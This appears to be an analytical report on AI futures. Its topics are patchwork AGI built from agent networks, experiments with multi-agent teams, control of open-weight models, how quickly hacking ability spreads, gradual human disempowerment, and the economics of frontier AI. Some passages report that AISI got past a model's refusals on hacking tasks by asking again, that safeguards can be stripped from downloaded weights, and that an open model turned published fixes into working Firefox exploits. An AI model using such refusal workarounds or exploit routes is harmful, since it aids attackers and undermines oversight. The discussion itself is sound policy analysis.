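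Safety tests could easily miss a patchwork AGI because developers usually test one model or agent at a time. Every agent in the example might fail a test of financial analysis that the group would pass. Nobody releases the network as a product, so it has no launch date by which testing must be done, and perhaps no owner to do it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They would still count a network that included people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

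General ability might emerge slowly as the network gained skills, or suddenly when someone introduced a better coordinator. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how both could happen. In the model, two agents meet and each either goes ahead or gives way. If both go ahead, each loses 1 point, and if both give way, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents without settled roles average 2.5 points, while agents that take complementary roles average 4.

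Each agent signals what it has tended to do before, so small differences between agents can grow into roles. These differences grow if a quantity called the loop gain exceeds 1, and fade otherwise. The gain depends on how long agents' reputations last, how well agents read the signals, how accurately the platform transmits them and how strong the existing conventions are. Doubling one factor could take the gain from 0.6 to 1.2, and cooperation would then start to organise itself. Depending on the conventions, roles appear one after another or many at once without warning. This shows that a sudden change is possible in principle, but the simulated agents are simple equations, not language models.

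### When a group outperforms its best member

Groups of models have an advantage when their members have different skills. Suppose ten specialised models each solve 90% of the problems in their own field and 30% of other problems, while one general model solves 60% everywhere. If a program always sends each problem to the right specialist, the group solves 90%. If the program chooses correctly 70% of the time, the group solves 72%. At 50%, the group does no better than the general model, so its advantage depends largely on how accurately the program identifies each problem's field.

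Groups of models also do well when answers are easy to check. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, and a checking program can pick out the right answer. But the tries may not be independent. If the model always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the rest, 100 copies will also solve only 5%. Copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems, and specialised versions of the same base model probably share many of those failures. Voting doesn't fix this, because the copies vote for the same wrong answer.

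Some tasks also include a step that none of the models can do. If a proof needs an idea that none of them can produce, even a million models won't finish it, however quickly they complete the rest.

Communication also gets harder as a group grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. An agent usually passes on a summary of what it has found, and the summary may leave out a detail another agent needed. Tomašev and colleagues reply that AI agents communicate much faster than people and that one coordinator can deal with every member directly. They add that copies of a single base model are less likely to work against each other. That is plausible, but copies are also less likely to have the different skills that make a group worth having.

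### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in a controlled experiment at Google and MIT. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a manager that handed out the work and checked it, some debated as equals, and a hybrid design had both a manager and debate. In the simplest design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers.

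Every team got the same prompts and tools as the single agent. Its members also had to split the amount of computation the single agent had, so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
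| Web research | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

Over all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did best on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could study regulation while others read company filings or looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an item by looking up the recipe and moving the blocks into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its computation on messages about these tasks.

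Teams that checked their work through a manager or a debate made about 23% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked separately made slightly more. But coordination took up a lot of the budget. The hybrid teams needed 44 turns of reasoning per task, compared with about 7 for a single agent.

The teams succeeded at financial analysis more often than a single agent with the same tools, which is useful. But the single agent already succeeded about a third of the time, so the teams didn't show an ability that every member lacked. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a patchwork than it seems, even though Tomašev and colleagues use the same kind of work as their example.

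Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a tendency at best, because office tasks are an exception in their data and the statistical support weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six kinds of task. If the tendency is real, teams help most with work that a model can barely do, and any given task stops needing a team as models improve.

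None of the nine models is known to run on a phone or laptop. They ranged from GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, to GPT-5 itself, a frontier model at the time, and users reach all of them over the internet. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about small models, though some teams did mix strong and weak models for web research. Mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of strong models only. Mixed teams of equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

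Strong workers under a weak manager also did better than weak workers under a strong one. This counts against the idea that a strong coordinator could suddenly make a crowd of weak agents far more capable.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models small enough to run on a laptop. They put up to eight copies of a model in a group chat, gave each a different personality and field of expertise, and had them discuss a question for three rounds before one copy wrote the answer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently did not benefit from working in groups. Models with 70 or 72 billion improved at first and then got worse as the group grew. In one version of the test, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 61% of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

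There were only 17 questions per subject, and Li and colleagues asked each one three times, so the drop from four agents to eight comes to four answers out of 51. The models were also old, from 2024. Li and colleagues think a model has to reach a certain level of ability before working in a group helps, and today's small models may have reached it. The copies also all had the same knowledge. Telling a copy it is an expert in interpreting data doesn't make it know more about data than the others, so this wasn't a test of models with complementary skills.

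Both experiments used groups of at most nine agents. Kim and colleagues calculate from their results that ten agents would need about 157 turns, or 22 times as many as one agent. A large network could avoid some of these extra turns by limiting which agents talk to each other, as companies do with departments. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, MacNet, that passed information only between neighbouring agents and grew to hundreds or thousands of them. Its performance also levelled off, following an S-shaped curve.

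These tests also don't involve users. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that researchers developed their rules for agent teams without a user, and argues that anyone who proposes a team to serve users should show that it beats a single agent. So far there is good evidence that groups of models can do more of certain kinds of work, but very little that a group of weak models can far exceed the best humans at nearly everything.

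### What wide ownership changes

Even if small models can't become superintelligent together, AI is harder to control when many people have it. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can withdraw it, watch for misuse or ban users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, points out that the company permanently loses these options once people have downloaded the weights. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private computers. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got around the refusal by asking again a few times.

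Laws that depend on training compute can miss small models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above that threshold, while Gemma 2 9B, the small model that nearly matched it a year later, is far below. A compute threshold may cover the frontier model in which a dangerous ability first appears but miss the cheaper models that acquire it later. It would also miss a patchwork of models that were each below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but then the rules would cover many harmless models.

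Restraint is also less likely to hold when there are more developers. If five companies could each take a dangerous step, and each had a 99% chance of deciding against it, there would be a 95% chance that all five held back. With 100 developers the chance falls to 37%, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. Real developers influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a pause that five companies could agree on would be very hard to arrange among thousands.

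Spreading AI among many users prevents one company or government from holding all the power it brings. A system that tried to seize control would have to contend with many others, and people could use some of those to detect it. Drexler argued that secret cooperation between AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. His argument is more convincing when the systems differ from one another. If millions of people run copies of the same few models, a flaw in one model could appear in all its copies at once.

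Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch messages and payments between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a model. They propose marketplaces in which each agent has an identity tied to its legal owner, permanent records show who did what, and automatic controls halt activity that grows too fast. These rules might work well in a marketplace that somebody runs, but someone with downloaded weights and bad intentions could stay outside it.

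### How quickly dangerous abilities spread

Researchers have measured the spread of one dangerous ability, hacking, fairly directly. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, such as finding a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the best closed models.

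AISI also ran simulated attacks on a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, but on average GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would probably be harder. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

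AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gives the newer GLM-5.3 a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The two organisations used different tests, and it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking. AISI warned that open models might not soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

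All these figures are for leading open-weight models of any size, and small models probably lag further behind, as they do on general tests.

A lag of several months helps defenders only if they use the time. Firefox's developers, for example, publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the weakness. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed just one click from the victim. Publishing a fix can therefore put users in more danger until they install it.

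Defenders get the same tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing models with dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Open models may well help skilled defenders as much as attackers, but organisations without skilled defenders would benefit little.

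For existential risk, the lag mainly helps estimate how long only a few companies might have an ability more dangerous than hacking. If that ability spread as fast as hacking ability has, and developers released the weights of models that had it, those few companies would have less than a year to find a defence.

### Losing influence without superintelligence

People might also lose control of their future without superintelligence or an attack. This could begin even in the fairly calm world that Hern expected. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how it could happen.

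People influence companies and governments through what they buy and how they vote, and also because these institutions need them. A company can't operate without workers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need in small steps, each of which looks sensible to whoever takes it.

A firm might replace some of its staff with AI agents because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, and firms pay less attention to what they want. The government collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less reason to keep citizens content. The AI companies use their wealth to influence the law, which makes it easier to replace more people. Normally voters could use the government to restrain companies, or take their money and labour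 elsewhere if the government failed them, but in this scenario both kinds of influence weaken together.

The change could be slow enough to escape notice. An organisation that hands over 5% of its remaining decisions to AI each year still makes 95% of its original decisions after one year, 60% after ten and 21% after thirty. By then it may have lost the staff who knew how to do the work, so taking the decisions back would be difficult and expensive.

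The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk involves one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, the economy could keep growing, with no collapse, while people had less and less say in what it produced.

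The main objection is that people won't hand over the decisions that matter most. Drexler expected AI to take over tactical decisions in fields such as missile defence and financial trading, where speed is critical. He thought strategy was different, because leaders have time to think and a great deal to lose. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can use its advice and still choose for themselves. He expected senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out.

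This is a good reason to doubt that presidents and chief executives will casually give up power. But they could keep formal authority and still have little influence over the options they choose from. Drexler himself imagined a leader under time pressure who scans a menu of AI-written options and picks one on instinct. Drexler also accepted that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

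His argument also applies only to the people at the top. A general keeps his authority when robots replace his soldiers, but the soldiers lose their power to refuse an order. If a small group kept control of strategy in this way, most people would lose their say over the future even though humans were still in charge. The loss would be existential only if it was permanent, which depends on whether the majority could still force a change once their labour and cooperation were no longer needed. Nobody has measured how far this process has gone, or shown that it has begun, and the argument for expecting it rests on what institutions would have reason to do.

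## Whether buyers settle for cheap and good enough

Hern expected a cheap, good-enough model to satisfy nearly everyone. He seems to have been about right on ordinary consumers, since most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. But the reliability route requires only some buyers who want more, and businesses have spent heavily on better models even with cheap ones available. A few hundred organisations each pay Anthropic at least $10 million a year. It is less clear whether businesses are paying for fewer errors or for new abilities, and how much of the money for frontier research comes from customers.

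### The case for good enough

Raffel (2026), a machine-learning researcher, argues in *When will language models be good enough?* that much of the ability of the newest models is wasted on what people ask them to do. For example, nobody needs a model that can settle open problems in mathematics to get a taco recipe. Raffel also retells Simon Willison's story of asking Anthropic's model Fable to fix a simple bug in an app's display. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, used a lot of computing power, and changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better.

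Better algorithms also keep making a given level of ability cheaper. Raffel cites a rate at which the compute needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model from May 2023 would take about a fortieth as much compute by December 2026. Customers get some of the savings. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

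Raffel points to reports that open-weight models on modest home computers are now nearly as useful for programming as the frontier models of late 2025, provided someone builds good software around them. Raffel's other example of a mediocre model in clever software is a recent AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, so a world of good-enough models might not be as calm as the one Hern imagined.

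Raffel suspects that in many cases extra ability adds little except "the ability to be lazy", but people pay a lot for that. If a programmer costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour to set up tools for a weak model, a stronger model that needs no setup is worth up to $50 more for that job. The advantage shrinks once programmers can reuse tools that somebody else has shared, so it should be largest for unusual work and smallest for common requests such as recipes.

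### What stopped faster airliners

Raffel, like Hern, compares AI with supersonic flight. In the 1960s Boeing treated the 747 as a side project while it worked on a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747, because supersonic aircraft cost too much to build and fly, made loud booms, and saved passengers only a few hours. Each of these obstacles has only a loose counterpart in AI.

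Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 with four times as many people aboard. Airlines paid for that fuel on every flight, much as AI companies pay for computing each time a model answers, and a model that reasons at length uses more of it. But the cost of computing an answer of a given quality has fallen quickly, whereas a supersonic seat never became cheap. Someone who can't afford the best model this year can probably afford an equally good one in a year or two. Falling costs help advanced AI reach a mass market, but they also give customers a reason to wait instead of paying for the best model now.

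Development costs are a closer match. Raffel reports that the cost of training frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, and that leaked documents suggest OpenAI's training costs have reached roughly $10 billion. Spread over 100 million paying customers, that is $100 each. After two more years of fivefold growth, it would be $2,500 each, which few households would pay for a chatbot. Unless the number of customers or the amount each one pays rose enormously, the growth in training costs would have to stop.

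Noise also hurt Concorde, because its sonic booms disturbed people on the ground who got no benefit from the flights. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which ruled out many of the most profitable routes. AI also burdens people who don't use it. Raffel gives the example of energy use, and the dangers this report examines would fall on everyone. So far, no comparable rule has closed off most of the market for frontier models. That could change, and Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026) mentions a political backlash against the industry after the American elections of November 2026.

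The comparison with Concorde is weakest for passengers. A slow airliner reaches the same city as a fast one a few hours later, but a weak model may never finish the job, so a better model can do work that customers couldn't buy from a machine before. A company that saves an employee's time also saves money and can spend some of it on the model, while few of Concorde's passengers could recover the price of a ticket this way.

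### Which models people use

The best-known count of use by model size comes from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of this traffic and sorted open-weight models into small (fewer than 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (more than 70 billion). Small models' share of use fell overall, while use of medium models rose sharply.

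The OpenRouter data are a poor guide to whether the cheapest models will win, although they look bad for that idea. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on the AI company Mozilla.ai's blog, disputes that small models are in decline and argues for looking beyond OpenRouter. Local use is one of the main reasons to choose a small model, but OpenRouter doesn't count the use of models that run on people's own laptops. A model with 30 billion parameters counts as medium but fits on one gaming graphics card, so some of the move from small to medium may be people choosing the best model their own machine can hold. Counting tokens also gives great weight to programming agents, which can process more text in an afternoon than most people type in a year.

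Apple's newer iPhones run a model of about 3 billion parameters for simple jobs and send harder requests to larger models in data centres. In January 2026 Apple agreed with Google to base its next generation of models on Gemini, Google's family of large models. Apple earns most of its money from devices and would save on data centres if the phone could handle every request, so the agreement suggests that its own small models weren't good enough for what it wanted to offer.

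ChatGPT is the clearest case of people settling for the cheap option. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI told investors in November it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of the people who use ChatGPT each week. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than a billion pay nothing. But they use models in OpenAI's data centres and haven't chosen a small one. Hern was right that most people would have cheap AI on their phones, but for now much of it is cheap because advertisers, subscribers and investors cover the cost.

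### What customers pay

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from press reports, which often rely on unnamed people who have seen its investor presentations.

| Figure | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
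| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567 million | Company filing |
| OpenAI's revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI's operating loss, July to September 2026 | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source |
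| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the pace of late November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report |

Anthropic's yearly figures come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), its nine-month figure from Mint's report on the share sale, and its latest quarterly figure from BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the gap between them may be misleading. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue hadn't changed for two months and that its results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections.

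Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, and that about 250 spend $10 million or more. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, roughly $4 billion in six months. Some of these customers may build Claude into their own products, so part of this revenue could come indirectly from consumers.

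OpenAI has moved in the same direction. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, says that consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026. By August the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling shareholders that businesses supplied most of it, which she had not expected until the end of the year at the earliest. In July alone, consumer revenue grew by 20% and business revenue by 32%. If consumers supplied about half of OpenAI's revenue from July to September, that came to roughly $1.40 a month per weekly user.

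Business customers also seem quick to change supplier. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an OpenRouter analysis of some 120,000 companies that use tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had three quarters of their spending at the beginning of 2026, but by September the split was about even. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, credits a new frontier model and better programming tools. The shift suggests that many customers keep comparing models rather than settling for what they have, though price may have mattered as well as quality, since OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively.

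The market is splitting by the kind of work. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two other OpenAI models and is meant for high-volume routine work such as processing invoices. A company can use a cheap model for its invoices and an expensive one for its software, much as Hern expected ordinary users and rich buyers to want different things.

### A trillion dollars

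The three steps in Hern's illustration cost $111 billion in total, and one more step at the same rate of increase would cost $1 trillion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending for July to September 2026 at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. It puts their plans for the whole of 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, which would bring the two-year total to more than $1.1 trillion.

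The industry has spent a sum that sounded absurd in 2023, but it hasn't spent a trillion dollars on one more nine of reliability. The total includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos. It also includes data centres that Anthropic and OpenAI rent, so adding their computing bills would count the same machines twice.

The two AI companies' revenue was about $27 billion in the same quarter, around an eighth of the four firms' capital spending. The spending may not be wasteful, because a data centre can earn money for years and has many other customers. But what customers now spend on frontier AI wouldn't cover all this construction, and the builders are relying on much higher demand in future.

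### How much of the money buys reliability

AI companies spend money to serve more users, give models new abilities, cut errors, and keep up with rivals, but they don't publish how much they spend on each. The closest thing is an estimate by Tom's Hardware, based on Anthropic's filing, of how the company used its computing power in the first half of 2026.

| Use of computing power | Estimated cost | Share |
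|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $640 million | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Serving more users therefore took about a third of the spending. Most of the spending on reliability must be in the other two thirds, but a little of the first third also went to reliability, since a model that checks its work before answering uses more computing power to avoid errors.

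The research spending is hard to divide because one training run can make a model more reliable and also give it new abilities. Suppose a new model completes 80 of 100 programming tasks and its predecessor completed 60. The company can say that it halved the failures or that the model learned 20 new tasks. Finding out which happened would require testing both models on each task many times. If the old model succeeds on nine tries out of ten and the new one on all ten, the new model is more reliable. If the old model fails every time and the new one succeeds, the new model has gained an ability. Customers rarely see results from repeated tests, and they pay for both kinds of improvement together.

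Rivalry is a motive for all of this spending. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it can't do this. If this reading is right, Anthropic would keep training better models even if its present customers were satisfied.

How much a buyer should pay for fewer errors depends on how much each mistake costs. The table below shows what each extra nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) is worth over a million requests, assuming every mistake costs the same.

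| Improvement | Mistakes prevented | Value if a mistake costs 10 cents | Value if a mistake costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | 9,000 | $900 | $900,000 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 900 | $90 | $90,000 |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | 90 | $9 | $9,000 |

Each extra nine of reliability is worth a tenth as much as the last, but in Hern's illustration it costs ten times as much. On these assumptions, even buyers whose mistakes are expensive soon stop paying for more. The main exception is a nine that lets a company stop using people to check the model's answers. If checking costs $1 per answer, a million requests cost $1 million to check, and a model good enough to go unchecked saves nearly all of that at once. A buyer could sensibly pay far more for that nine than the errors it prevents would justify.

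The programming boom hasn't really tested whether buyers will pay for reliability beyond 99%. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a single agent fixed only 52% of the software bugs it was given. Companies rushed to buy programming agents anyway, probably mostly to make frequent failures less frequent. That is good evidence of demand for better models when cheap ones fall well short, but the reliability route's first premise is about customers who already have a model that is right 99% of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT users come closest to that position when they ask simple questions, and more than nine in ten of them don't pay.

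### Who finances frontier research

Consumer products could finance frontier research. If subscriptions and advertisements bring in more than it costs to answer people's questions, the company can spend the difference on training a better model, which attracts more customers, and the cycle repeats. Popularity also helps persuade investors that a much larger market is coming, so a chatbot with a billion users who don't pay can still help its owner raise money.

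OpenAI comes closest to this description, but its consumers cover only a small part of its costs. From July to September, it had $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its operating costs must have been about $21 billion. If half of the revenue came from consumers, then consumers and businesses each covered about a quarter of those costs, and investors' money covered the rest. Consumers contributed even less to research, because some of their money went to serving them and ChatGPT's free users.

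Business customers pay for nearly all of Anthropic's costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent only 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, and had 66 cents left after also paying for marketing and partner fees. That was almost enough to pay for research, leaving an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

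Some of that revenue may come from other AI developers who are using Anthropic's expensive models to make cheaper ones. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

Big technology firms fund research partly with income from consumer products, mostly older ones. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertisements shown to people searching the web or using social media. AI products haven't replaced that income. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, Google's managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary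 search links.

Even these firms have begun to spend more than they take in. From July to September 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their businesses generated, and only Microsoft covered its capital spending. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four firms and Oracle, another data-centre operator, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, which pays them for computing power, so some of their investment comes back to them as revenue.

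Consumer AI therefore funds a real but fairly small part of frontier research. Its indirect effect may have been larger, since ChatGPT's popularity probably drew in many of the investors and business customers who now provide most of the funding. Revenue figures can't show how much of that money would have come without ChatGPT.

### What a fall in investment would change

Investors were nervous in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months. The bank estimates that these operators could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. Customers seemed more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July and found that 73% expected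 to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned to cut them. But companies can change their budgets quickly, and the survey came before growth slowed in the autumn.

AI companies can't change their own commitments so easily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is bound by its purchase commitments and leases while its customers can leave at any time. These obligations come to $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic will need yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending, and raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation.

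Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for tenfold yearly growth and grew only fivefold. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, a pace that would multiply it about 4.7 times in a year. This doesn't mean Anthropic is close to bankruptcy, because it has since raised another $107 billion and may not have planned for tenfold growth from such a high starting point. But a company can grow this fast and still earn too little to cover what it has promised to pay.

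OpenAI would probably suffer first if investment fell, since investors' money covers about half of its costs. By November it had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted in its latest funding round. Anthropic could keep serving customers from its own revenue, but according to BOL News, Anthropic has warned that tighter credit might delay or reduce the computing capacity its partners have promised to build.

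A company short of money would have good reason to cut research before it cut service, because serving customers is profitable and research takes most of the computing power. Existing models would stay on sale while new ones arrived more slowly, and businesses would still pay for improvements that quickly earned back their cost. The market would then look more like the one Hern and Raffel describe. The data centres would still be there after a crash, and their cheap computing power could help smaller developers, although small models would have less frontier progress to learn from.

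Supersonic flight is a precedent for a sudden stop. The American government was paying for most of Boeing's supersonic project, which ended when Congress withdrew the money in 1971, before Boeing had finished building an aircraft. Frontier AI already has paying customers. In the autumn of 2026, customers of Anthropic and OpenAI alone were paying at a rate of about $130 billion a year, so a loss of investment would be more likely to slow frontier AI than to end it.

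## How reliability sets the length of task a system can finish

Buyers who want AI to finish long tasks have more reason to keep paying for reliability than buyers who need only single answers, because even a low error rate adds up over hundreds of steps. For single answers, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, is worth less than the one before.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

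Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It then finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries.

The agent finishes a task of length n half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). For a stricter standard, such as 99% success on the whole task, 0.99 replaces 0.5. The last two columns of the table add the prices from Hern's illustration.

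| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 99% of the time | Extra spending | Cost of each added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | (starting point) | |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | $1 billion | $1.6 million |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | $10 billion | $1.6 million |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 1,000 | $100 billion | $1.6 million |

The cost of each added step, measured at the task length the system finishes half the time, stays the same with every nine, unlike the cost of each error avoided, because each tenfold rise in cost buys a tenfold rise in length. The $1.6 million figure is based on invented prices and has no significance by itself. If the value of an agent's work grows in proportion to its length, a buyer who found the first nine worth the money would also find the next one worth it. This depends on the price rising only tenfold per nine. If it rose a hundredfold,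 each added step would cost ten times as much as before.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for continued spending on AI. Employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task an agent can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps an agent can finish, though it looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single questions. The paper uses the formula only as an illustration, because real models don't have constant accuracy and can sometimes correct themselves.

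### A task with nothing to work out

To see how far models depart from the formula, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most people could do this for a long time with a pencil.

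The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do every step. A small model running on a phone may therefore match a large one on a single question but fall far behind over fifty.

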